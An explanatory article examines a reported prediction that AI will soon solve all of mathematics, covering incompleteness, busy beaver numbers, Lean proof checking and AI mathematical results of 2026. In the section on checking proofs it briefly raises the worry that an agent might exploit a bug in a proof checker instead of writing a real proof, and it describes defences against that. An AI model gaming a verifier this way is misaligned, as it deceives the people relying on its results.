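# Salim Ismail's prediction that AI will soon solve all of mathematics and cure cancer

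## What Ismail said, and who he is

In October 2026 the author and entrepreneur Salim Ismail predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon solve all of mathematics, and that this will enable breakthroughs in physics and biology, including a cure for cancer. In support, he said that AI capability doubles every 10 weeks and that recursive self-improvement (RSI) is about 85 percent of the way there. In RSI, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better.

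By then, such talk had spread well beyond technology circles. In TIME magazine, *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) described how companies including Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to automate AI research. Five days after Ismail's remarks, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and bankers at an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok that the "singularity" had begun. Introducing the text of that speech in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) pointed to AI that was starting to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. Ismail went further by predicting that AI would solve all of mathematics and giving figures for the pace of progress.

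### The conference

DBS, Singapore's largest bank, held its first Asia Future Forward Conference on 12 October 2026 at the Suntec convention centre. About 700 of the bank's corporate and wealth-management clients attended, according to 金融界's *AI重塑全球格局，首届星展亚洲前瞻峰会2026在新加坡举办* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. The theme was "Intentional AI", the idea that AI does most good when people use it for a specific purpose with measurable results. Two weeks earlier, the bank's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, told Lee (2026), in *Discussing the future of AI in Singapore and Asia*, that the conference was meant to provide a platform for questions about the next phase of AI growth and to establish DBS as a neutral party that connects capital with AI projects across Asia.

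The bank has a financial interest in AI. As 金融界 reported, DBS finances data centres and brings technology founders together with investors. In 2025 it ran more than 2,000 of its own models across more than 430 uses, and it puts the value of that work at about 1 billion Singapore dollars. Ismail was speaking to investors and business owners, and the host gains when they take AI seriously. Forecasts by professional speakers are ordinary at such events, but a mathematician or an oncologist at a seminar would have been more likely to ask him for definitions.

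Other speakers that day touched on the same themes more cautiously. Tan said in her opening speech that specialised AI could now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years, according to 吳 (2026), *星展峰會談未來變局 陳淑珊：AI崛起與地緣政治重塑亞洲*, in Taiwan's Liberty Times. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, described a scenario in which AI spreads at scale over a decade or so, slowly enough for displaced workers to retrain (Devaraj, 2026, *S’pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI*). He was talking about employers' adoption of AI, which can lag far behind what the technology can do, so the decade does not contradict Ismail's "soon". At two other Singapore conferences on 7 October, investors and policymakers worried about inflated share prices and about autonomous systems escaping human control, according to AsiaOne's *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers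 at Singapore forums* (2026).

### What is on record

Ismail's remarks are available only as a short paraphrase, without a transcript, so none of the words above should be read as a quotation. The published accounts of the conference do not supply his wording. 鉅亨網's *首屆星展亞洲峰會明登場聚焦AI TikTok周受資、Intel陳立武等重量級領袖對談*, a Taiwanese preview published the day before, describes the programme but does not name Ismail. Wong was to talk with Tan, who would also talk with Lip-Bu Tan of Intel and Hock Tan of Broadcom about where the next trillion dollars of AI value would arise. Shou Chew of TikTok was to talk with the bank's head of consumer banking and wealth management. A co-founder of Hesai, which makes sensors for cars and robots, had the session on physical AI, and Jenny Johnson of the fund manager Franklin Templeton joined one on capital flows. Ismail is also not among the headline speakers in the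 bank's press release of 2 October, DBS (2026).

Ismail's absence from these accounts is only weak evidence that he did not speak. DBS's own conference page, *Navigating Asia's Momentum*, lists ten speakers by job title and also omits Wong, who certainly spoke. The same-day reports each focus on one or two speakers. 吳 covered Tan's speech, Devaraj covered the dialogue with Wong, and 金融界 quoted only Tan. The same is true of 郝 and 杨 (2026), who wrote about the event the next day in *首届星展亚洲前瞻峰会举行 聚焦AI规模化应用与价值创造*. A speaker outside the headline sessions could easily have gone unreported. Still, none of these accounts confirms the remarks or shows whether Ismail made them in a keynote, on a panel or in answer to a question, so the attribution rests on the paraphrase.

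Four things that matter for judging the prediction are therefore missing:

- A date for "soon". If Ismail meant two years, anyone can check the result in late 2028. If he meant twenty, hardly anything known today could count against him.
- The measure that doubles. A capability doubling time is the time in which a stated measure of what AI can do doubles, and it has no meaning until somebody names the measure.
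- What the 85 percent is a percentage of. It might be the share of AI research that AI already does, or a position on some other scale.
- Whether Ismail himself promised a cure for cancer. He may have said exactly that. He may also have said something looser about medicine that a listener then sharpened.

He may have supplied any of these on stage or on another occasion, so their absence is a poor reason to assume that he had nothing definite in mind. Without them, it makes sense to test several readings of each claim.

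### Ismail's career and his book

Ismail studied physics at the University of Waterloo in Canada and made his career in software companies. According to Speakers Associates, a bureau that markets him as a speaker, he was a vice-president at Yahoo and was involved in seven start-ups, the last of which, Angstro, was sold to Google in 2010. From 2008 to 2010 he was executive director of Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that teaches executives and entrepreneurs about fast-moving technologies. The bureau also calls him the organisation's founder, but Peter Diamandis, who started the XPRIZE Foundation and its technology prizes, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil are usually credited as the founders, with Ismail as the first person to run it.

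He is best known for *Exponential Organizations* (2014), which he wrote with Michael Malone and Yuri van Geest. The book defines an exponential organisation as one whose output is at least ten times that of its peers, because it organises itself around technologies that are improving quickly. One of its leading examples compares two acquisitions. In 2007 Nokia agreed to pay about 8 billion dollars for Navteq, a mapping company with traffic sensors in the roads. Waze, a small Israeli firm, collected the same kind of information from its users' phones, at almost no cost for each additional driver. Google bought Waze in 2013 for about 1 billion dollars. By then, Nokia's investment had lost most of its value. From cases like this, the authors draw ten working habits, such as hiring staff on demand and renting equipment instead of owning it, along with a very ambitious statement of purpose. The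 cases are mostly firms that had already succeeded when the authors picked them, so a reader cannot tell how many others had the same habits and failed.

The book takes its reasoning from Kurzweil. Computing power per dollar has doubled at a fairly steady rate for decades. Kurzweil argues that once any field comes to depend on information, what a dollar buys in it also starts to double, about once a year. He says it keeps doubling because a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limits. He counts biotechnology and medicine among the fields that now depend on information.

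In the 2026 prediction, too, progress starts in something made purely of information and spreads to the physical world, at a speed given as a doubling time. But the doubling time is now 10 weeks, which means about five doublings a year instead of the book's one. The quantity that doubles is also vaguer. An engineer can calculate computing power per dollar from a price list, but "AI capability" has no agreed unit. Someone who has watched one well-defined trend hold for decades has some reason to expect other trends to hold, but how much reason depends on whether those trends measure something equally definite.

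Ismail went on to found OpenExO, which offers training and consulting based on the book, and he has an investment fund. He is also a regular panellist on *Moonshots*, the podcast on which Diamandis and guests discuss the week's technology news. Diamandis co-wrote the second edition of the book and holds views close to those in the prediction. In the episode *Peter Diamandis on The Singularity, AI's exponential development and space* of Two in Pod, the podcast Tan hosts for DBS, Diamandis told her that the singularity is already here, meaning that technology now changes faster than people can predict. That idea is in tension with a forecast as specific as Ismail's. It is unclear whether Ismail had used the 10-week or the 85 percent figure before October, on *Moonshots* or elsewhere.

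His expertise is in how companies respond to new technology. He is not a research mathematician, a developer of AI models or a cancer specialist, and on those subjects he relays and combines other people's findings. His income depends in several ways on the belief that technology is accelerating. Speakers Associates, for example, sells his talks with the promise that companies can learn to grow ten times faster. Nearly everyone who speaks on the subject with inside knowledge, including Clark, has a similar interest to some degree. That interest is a reason to find the source of a figure before relying on it, but it doesn't affect whether the figure is true.

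### AI models and agents

The systems behind predictions like this one are mostly large language models. A large language model is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text across a vast body of writing, using a program that adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. Then they train it on tasks such as math problems and programming exercises, and reward the attempts that succeed. This second stage works best where a computer can check an answer quickly and reliably, which is easy for code or a formal proof (one written so that a program can check every step) and much harder for a proposed drug. The trained model responds to a request by producing text, often after working through the problem at length. An agent is a model with a surrounding program that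 lets it act. The model proposes a step, such as running code or searching the literature, and the program carries it out and returns the result. The model uses the result to generate the next step, and this repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Researchers often rate agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours a skilled person would need, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Agents that design and test better AI models are doing part of the work that recursive self-improvement would require.

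### The prediction as five claims

Ismail's prediction runs together several statements that call for different evidence. Taken apart, they are these:

1. AI will soon solve all of mathematics.
2. Solving mathematics will open the way to breakthroughs in physics and biology.
3. Those breakthroughs will include a cure for cancer.
4. AI capability doubles every 10 weeks.
5. Recursive self-improvement is about 85 percent complete.

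The order of the claims is a reconstruction. In the paraphrase, the last two claims, that AI is improving very fast and that it is close to improving itself, appear as support for the rest. They are most naturally read as the reasons for "soon". The first three claims are forecasts. Only the last two are about the present, so evidence from late 2026 can in principle settle them, once it is clear what to measure.

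Even if the two figures are exactly right, they could establish only speed. It would still be unclear whether mathematics can ever be finished, and whether a cure for cancer depends on better theory or on years of trials in patients. AI might also transform mathematics later than Ismail expects, even if both figures are badly wrong.

The relationship between the figures is also unclear. They might be two separate pieces of evidence. But if AI already does much of the research that improves AI, that could be why capability is doubling so quickly, in which case the fifth claim explains the fourth and adds little independent support. On another reading, the 85 percent measures how close AI is to a threshold beyond which capability would double even faster than every 10 weeks.

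Ismail is similarly vague about how solving mathematics would lead to advances in the sciences. He may have meant that unsolved mathematical problems are holding up physicists and biologists, who will make progress once they have the solutions. Or he may have meant that an AI able to solve all of mathematics would be capable enough to do physics and biology too. On that second reading, solving mathematics is a sign of general ability, and the case for a cancer cure would have to rest on what such an AI could do in biology, where an answer usually has to come from an experiment.

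## What it would mean to solve all of mathematics

Solving all of mathematics could mean at least four things. From the strongest to the weakest:

- A single algorithm decides whether any given mathematical statement is true.
- AI proves or refutes every statement that anyone has posed.
- AI settles the famous open problems.
- AI proves theorems better than any mathematician does.

Chess shows how easily these meanings can be confused. In game theory, solving chess means working out the result of perfect play from the opening position, which nobody has done. Yet Fortune (2026), reporting on an AI result in algebra, wrote that IBM's computer Deep Blue "solved" chess (Fortune's quotation marks) by beating Garry Kasparov in 1997. AGI Friday's December 2025 newsletter post *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* uses similarly sweeping language about mathematics but argues only that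 AI will beat people at any task with clear enough criteria for success. Ismail may have been making the same limited claim.

### Why no algorithm can decide everything

In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert wanted a set of axioms that would settle every mathematical question and a mechanical procedure for finding the answers. By 1936 Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing had shown that neither can exist.

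Axioms are the assumptions from which mathematicians prove everything else. The standard axioms, ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), describe sets, and mathematicians can derive nearly all of their subject from them. In 1931 Gödel proved that some true statements cannot be proved in such a system, as Wolchover (2026) explains in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*. His theorem covers any consistent system (one that never proves a contradiction) that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list.

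Gödel coded statements and proofs as numbers, which turned questions about proofs into questions about arithmetic. He then constructed a statement, usually labelled G, that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G. If the system proved G, G would be false. So if the system proves only true statements, it has no proof of G, and G is true. If G is added to the axioms, the same construction produces a new unprovable statement for the enlarged system. Gödel also showed, in his second theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

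Turing's result concerns programs. Some programs finish and some run forever, and he asked whether a single method could tell which do which. This is the halting problem. In its usual modern form, his argument goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a program H that takes any program and any input, and always correctly reports whether that program would halt on that input.
2. Use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out whether P would halt when its input is its own text.
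3. If H reports that P would halt, D goes into an endless loop. If H reports that P would run forever, D stops.
4. Now give D its own text. If D halts, H must have reported that it would run forever. If D runs forever, H must have reported that it would halt.
5. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

Whether a particular program halts is a precise mathematical question, so an algorithm that could decide every mathematical statement would also solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that. AI models are programs too, so they have the same limit, and faster chips or self-improvement would not remove it.

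The halting problem turns up even in school algebra. A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients for which only whole-number solutions count. For example, x² + y² = z² has the solution 3, 4, 5. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a procedure to tell which of these equations have solutions. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that there isn't one. They showed how to turn any program into an equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts. A computer can find a solution, if there is one, by trying all the numbers in turn, but there is no general way to tell whether the search will ever end.

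### The Busy Beaver numbers

A function that Tibor Radó introduced in 1962 shows how soon these limits appear. It uses Turing machines, which are simple imaginary computers. A machine works on an endless tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1, and is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, the state and the symbol under the machine determine what it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next, as Aaronson (2020) explains in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*. There are only finitely many machines with n states, and the Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any of them takes before halting when started on a tape of zeros.

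| States | BB(n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | Unknown, but too large to write out in digits |
| 215 or more | No value is provable from the standard axioms |

No program can compute BB(n) for every n. Scott Aaronson explains why in his post *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870*. Anyone who knew BB(n) could run an n-state machine for that many steps and, if it was still running, know that it would never stop. A method for computing all the values would therefore solve the halting problem.

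Some individual values can still be found. An online group, mostly of amateurs, established BB(5) in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof. The group reduced nearly 17 trillion five-state machines to 181,385,789 that they had to examine, and wrote programs that recognised common kinds of endless behaviour. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs, including one that settles into a repeating loop only after more than 10⁵¹ steps. The group checked the whole argument with Coq, a program that verifies formal proofs.

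With six states, the problem involves unsolved mathematics. A machine called Antihydra in effect starts with the number 8, repeatedly multiplies by one and a half and rounds down, and halts only if the odd results ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even results seem to occur about equally often, so the machine almost certainly never halts, but nobody has proved it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), the question is closely related to the Collatz conjecture, another puzzle about repeating a simple rule. The best lower limit in BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* is the value of the third in a series of towers of exponents, all made of tens. The first tower has eight tens, and the value of each tower is the number of tens in the next.

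AI is already helping with the six-state machines. The hunters reduced the number of undecided machines to below 1,000 in August, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026). The September issue of *TMBR* (2026) credits AI with much of a further rise in solved machines.

Later in the busy beaver sequence, the axioms themselves are the obstacle. A machine can be built to search every possible proof from a set of axioms and halt only if it finds a contradiction. Suppose such a machine has 215 states and uses axioms that are consistent exactly when the standard ones are. If the standard axioms proved that BB(215) was some number b, they would also prove that the machine never halts, since one could check that it was still running after b steps. They would then prove their own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out unless they are inconsistent.

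Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, presented the first explicit machine, with 7,910 states, for which the standard axioms cannot prove whether it halts. Others had cut the number of states to 432 by August 2025, and four new records followed between 11 and 21 October 2026, the same fortnight as Ismail's talk. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, ChatGPT helped with the 254-state and 230-state machines, and Claude helped write formal proofs for both and for the current record of 215 states. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) remarked on how little the 230-state machine uses, apparently a single template for generating axioms. Aaronson conjectures that the standard axioms cannot determine even the value of BB(20).

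BB(215) is still a definite whole number. Mathematicians could adopt stronger axioms that determine it, but any list of true axioms that a program can generate will fail to determine BB(n) for some larger n.

### Whether "neither" is an answer

Logicians call a statement independent of a set of axioms if the axioms can neither prove nor refute it. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis. In the 1870s Georg Cantor proved that there are more points on a line than whole numbers, although both collections are infinite. He conjectured that no set has a size in between. In 1938 Gödel showed that the standard axioms cannot refute this conjecture. He described a universe containing only sets that can be defined in stages from earlier ones, and showed that it satisfies both the axioms and the hypothesis. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that the axioms cannot prove the hypothesis either. His technique,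 forcing, adds new points to the line so that the axioms still hold but an in-between size appears. Both results assume that the axioms are consistent.

Mathematicians disagree about whether that solved Cantor's problem. Some set theorists compare it with the discovery that Euclid's parallel postulate holds in some geometries and fails in others. They think there are many legitimate universes of sets, and that the question is settled once we know in which of them the hypothesis holds. Gödel thought the hypothesis was definitely true or false, and that mathematicians needed better axioms to find out which. Hugh Woodin, who has spent decades looking for such axioms, has argued for each answer at different times.

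The two views imply different tasks for an AI. A program can check a proof of independence like any other proof. But if Gödel was right, an AI would also have to make a convincing case for a new axiom, and a proof checker cannot test whether that case is convincing.

Proving that the standard axioms can't settle a question about whole numbers sometimes reveals the answer. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If it were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and a computer could confirm this by checking finitely many sums, which would refute the conjecture from the standard axioms. So a proof that those axioms cannot refute the conjecture would show that it is true. The same reasoning applies to any claim that a single checkable counterexample would disprove, but not to the claim that there are infinitely many pairs of primes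 two apart, because no single number could disprove that.

### Proofs too long to find

Even when the axioms settle a question, the shortest proof may be far too long for any computer to store. This too follows from Turing's result. Suppose a formula could use the length of any provable statement to calculate an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. One could then learn whether a program halts by trying every possible proof that it does, up to that limit. A program that halts always has such a proof, namely a record of its run, so if the search found nothing, the program must run forever. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so any limit computed this way will be too low for some short provable statements.

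The logician Harvey Friedman found less artificial examples. In 1960 Joseph Kruskal had proved a theorem about trees, which are branching diagrams. Friedman used it to derive a series of statements about finite trees, one for each whole number. Every statement can be proved from the usual axioms of arithmetic, but the shortest proofs soon become too long to write out. With axioms about infinite sets, a short argument proves all the statements at once. An AI stuck on a problem might therefore do better by using stronger axioms than by searching longer.

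Proofs of ordinary length can also be hard to find. Computers can check such proofs quickly, but whether they could also always find them quickly is essentially the open question known as P versus NP.

### How much these limits matter

A defender of Ismail can fairly reply that the same theorems also limit people. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued otherwise, saying that people can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true. But they can see this only if they already know that the axioms are consistent, and they have no special way of knowing that. If an AI did all the mathematics that people could ever have done, few would object to calling mathematics "solved" just because the AI had not found BB(215).

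The limits also seldom affect the questions that mathematicians work on. An undecidable problem is a class of questions that no single algorithm can answer in every case, but individual questions in the class may still be answerable. Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s that the equations in Fermat's Last Theorem have no solutions in positive whole numbers, although there is no general method for Diophantine equations. Most of the independent statements that mathematicians have come across by accident concern infinite sets. Cohen's technique cannot show that a statement of ordinary arithmetic is independent, because it does not change the whole numbers.

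People have also been too quick to declare particular problems hopeless. In 1963 Radó called the search for BB(4) "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady later published a proof of its value. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that BB(5) is 47,176,870, and the amateurs have since proved it. Blanchard and colleagues quote both men at the start of their paper.

Experts have erred in the other direction too. The logic of bunched implications, a system from the late 1990s, is related to methods for checking how programs use memory. For more than 20 years, specialists believed that an algorithm could decide which of its formulas are provable, and some published incorrect proofs of this. In 2026 Galatos, Jipsen, Knudstorp and Ramanayake proved that no such algorithm exists, as Larchey-Wendling recounts in *The logic of Bunched Implications is undecidable, mechanized in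 Rocq*. Mathematicians also tend to work on questions they have some hope of answering, so their experience may understate how often an AI trying to answer every question would get stuck.

The reply works well for a modest version of Ismail's claim. It's less help with the word "all".

### What proving leaves out

Many mathematicians have a different objection, that proving theorems is only part of their work. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Terence Tao argued that the field needed to start asking philosophical questions about its goals and values, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

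Part of the work of mathematics is choosing questions. A computer can generate true statements forever, but nearly all of them will be worthless. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue in *Mathematics of the Future* that even if AI leaves people with little to contribute to research, mathematicians will still have to formulate questions and decide which come first. They sensibly concede that AI may eventually do this better too.

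Another part of mathematics is finding the right concepts. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem of his own that he knew was true, and straightforward to prove, as soon as he thought of it. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and developing a framework in which he could express it. People can only pose questions using concepts they already have, so an AI could prove or refute everything anyone has posed and still leave untouched the mathematics that nobody yet knows how to ask about. But hard proofs often need new definitions, so an AI that is good at proving theorems presumably has some ability to form concepts. It is difficult to judge how much, because there is no equivalent of a proof checker for new concepts.

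Avigad (2026) argues in *Mathematical Understanding* that the goals of mathematics go beyond true statements, and that people ultimately look to it for understanding. He opens with a passage by William Thurston, the 1982 Fields medalist, who thought mathematicians should measure their success by whether they help people think more clearly. Collas (2026) also starts from Thurston, and describes mathematics as a way of deciphering the world and acting on it rather than a stock of results. Collas told the Taipei Times (2026) that shared knowledge was always the real product and that published theorems were its "residue". The newspaper adds that people may come to understand less of mathematics as software produces more of it.

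There was some sign of this in September, when mathematicians struggled to follow a proof by OpenAI's agents about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved...* (Landymore, 2026) reported that they found it nearly incomprehensible. The difficulty may be temporary, since human proofs have also taken years to digest, and AI can help explain results as well as find them. *From solving to ‘digesting’* (CNA, 2026), a November commentary, suggests that mathematicians could adapt by doing this digesting.

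Aougab (2026) goes further in *Navigating the AI crisis*, claiming that mathematics is by definition a human practice. If so, AI could never solve mathematics, whatever it proved. But Ismail could accept this definition and use another word for what AI would solve, because he wants the results for use in physics and medicine. The objection about understanding is harder for him to avoid, at least when scientists need to know why a result holds before they can adapt it to a new problem.

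### Which meanings remain possible

No algorithm can decide every mathematical statement, so no AI will ever provide one. Nor can an AI use the standard axioms to prove or refute everything people have already posed. If those axioms are consistent, they can't settle the continuum hypothesis or determine the value of the busy beaver number BB(215). If a proof that the axioms can't settle a question also counts as an answer, an AI might be able to answer every question on a fixed list. That isn't guaranteed, because some of the proofs may be too long to find, and people keep adding questions to the list.

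AI could settle the famous open problems, but how close it is to doing so depends on which list one uses. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. Only one had been solved by the start of 2026. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports two more solutions announced that year, both produced with the help of AI, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Hilbert's list of 1900 had 23 problems, including the continuum hypothesis and the search for a method for Diophantine equations. Most mathematicians regard both as resolved, although neither came out as Hilbert had hoped, so a negative result can count as a solution.

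No theorem prevents AI from becoming better at proving things than any mathematician. Avigad wrote in March 2026 that this would happen soon, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *The Mathematician's Essay*. In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society signed an open letter about the pace of AI. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) quotes their observation that in three months the leading models had gone from roughly the level of a strong student to solving several open research questions. Progress was still uneven in November, when a headline in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly series on mathematics and AI, described a race to find "high-ranking curves" as showing AI's current limits. Of the four meanings, becoming better at proof than any mathematician best fits Ismail's "soon".

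## What AI had proved by the end of 2026

When Ismail spoke on 12 October 2026, AI had been settling well-known open problems for less than five months. Its most famous result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, came nearly six weeks after his talk, so only earlier results were available as evidence for his first claim when he made it.

### Before the talk

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a suitably scaled square grid eventually gives more than any fixed multiple of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the grid, so that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01 or 1.001, the number of pairs eventually stays below n raised to that exponent. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this by showing that, for some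 fixed exponent above 1, arrangements of arbitrarily many points give more than n raised to that exponent. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes this as the first somewhat famous problem that a large language model had resolved.

In September, OpenAI's agents solved a prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, and an internal Anthropic model wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles had proved the theorem three decades earlier, so the formal proof added no new knowledge about numbers, but at 13 million lines it was a feat of scale. It also completed a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalize, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. Buzzard had been working on his own formal proof of the theorem.

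Six days before the talk, OpenAI released 722 papers, produced by an unreleased model, on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing at 100 to 1,000 dollars. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer regard as normal for research at this level.

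The most striking paper concerned the Riemann zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers s. Its zeros, the values of s where it equals 0, determine how irregularly the primes are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that this real part is always exactly 1/2. If no zero has a real part above some number σ, the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is off by at most about x^σ.

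Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of this strip. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that the strip has no zeros with a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰. The new result limits the error in estimating that number to about 10³⁵, and the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10²⁰. OpenAI said this proof did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, said nobody had imagined proving so much without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

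Another paper in the release concludes that no algorithm can tell which Diophantine equations have solutions in fractions. Hilbert had asked the question about whole numbers, for which no such algorithm exists either. The proof relies on two other new papers in the release, so an error in either would invalidate it too.

Anyone who followed that week's news had good reason to expect a lot from AI in mathematics. The release is also the last major result Ismail could have had in mind.

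### How a computer checks a proof

Nobody can referee 722 papers in a week, and a model can write a wrong proof as fluently as a right one. Much of the confidence in these results comes from Lean, a programming language in which people and AI models can write formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, among the theorems that already had formal proofs. Thomas Hales himself had announced a proof of the conjecture in 1998, but the referees could not fully certify it. He then led a team that finished a formal version in 2014.

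Lean treats a statement as a type of object, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "A implies B", for example, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a proof therefore resembles the routine programming task of confirming that a function returns the type of object it is declared to return. A small program called the kernel does this for every step. A proof can come from any method, including guesswork or a language model, because the kernel checks only the finished object.

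Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked, instead of starting from the axioms each time. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how each addition makes later proofs quicker to write.

A proof that Lean accepts can still mislead. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard lists questions to ask before trusting such a proof, especially if an AI wrote it. The first is whether the formal statement means what its author intended. He gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of that version, but a slip can also make a statement true and much easier to prove than intended.

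In the October release, a result that came with Lean code did not necessarily have its main theorem checked in Lean. Of the 290 such results, Xena counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a 1960 conjecture of Christer Lech in algebra, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

Long definitions make the problem worse. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is among the longest in mathematics. Someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions to be sure what the formal proof establishes, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalization effort but warn that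 a rushed one would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely waste resources.

The kernel may also contain a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026 and that some people worried an agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof. He has never seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. The usual precaution is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different programmers, since those checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner went further and wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

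### Why mathematics moved first

A verifiable domain is a field where people or programs can check a proposed answer quickly, easily and reliably. Mathematics fits that description better than almost any other field, which helps AI.

One use of a proof checker is to train models. Developers can reward a model for each proof the checker accepts, so nobody has to grade its attempts or even know the answers. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned this way, mostly from problems that another program had translated into the formal language Lean. In 2024, together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

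A proof checker such as Lean also makes search practical. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is above 99 percent. The checker rejects the failed attempts, so they use up only computing time. Otherwise somebody would have to find the correct proof among thousands of plausible failures, which might take longer than proving the theorem. An agent can also use Lean's error messages, which show which step failed and what remained to be proved there.

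This doesn't explain everything, because more than half of the results in the October release had no complete Lean proof. The model can evidently reason in ordinary mathematical prose too. But prose proofs are easier to grade than most kinds of work, because whether a step is correct doesn't depend on the reader's taste, and nobody has to run an experiment to find an error.

People disagree about how far this ability carries over to other tasks. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the same methods to work on anything that can definitely be tested. Williams says models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The two views are compatible, because there is no quick way to test whether a wedding is good.

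### After the talk

On 26 October OpenAI announced three discoveries, two of them in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. Ripples on a pond can converge on a point and make a tall spike for an instant. The conjecture is that such spikes are much milder on average over a short period than at the worst single moment, and it gives an exact estimate of how much milder. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October and had formalized it in Lean a day later.

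Mathematicians wanted this result partly because they had long known that it would imply the Kakeya conjecture, which is about sets that contain a line segment of length one in every direction. Such a set can have zero area or volume, but the conjecture says that it must still have the full dimension of the space around it. In three dimensions, for example, it cannot be as thin as a surface. The new proof covers every dimension. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had announced a proof for three dimensions only in 2025, after decades of partial results by others.

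OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as a form of raw research data. People's main contribution to these results comes after the proof, and OpenAI asked outside experts to organize groups to work through the manuscripts.

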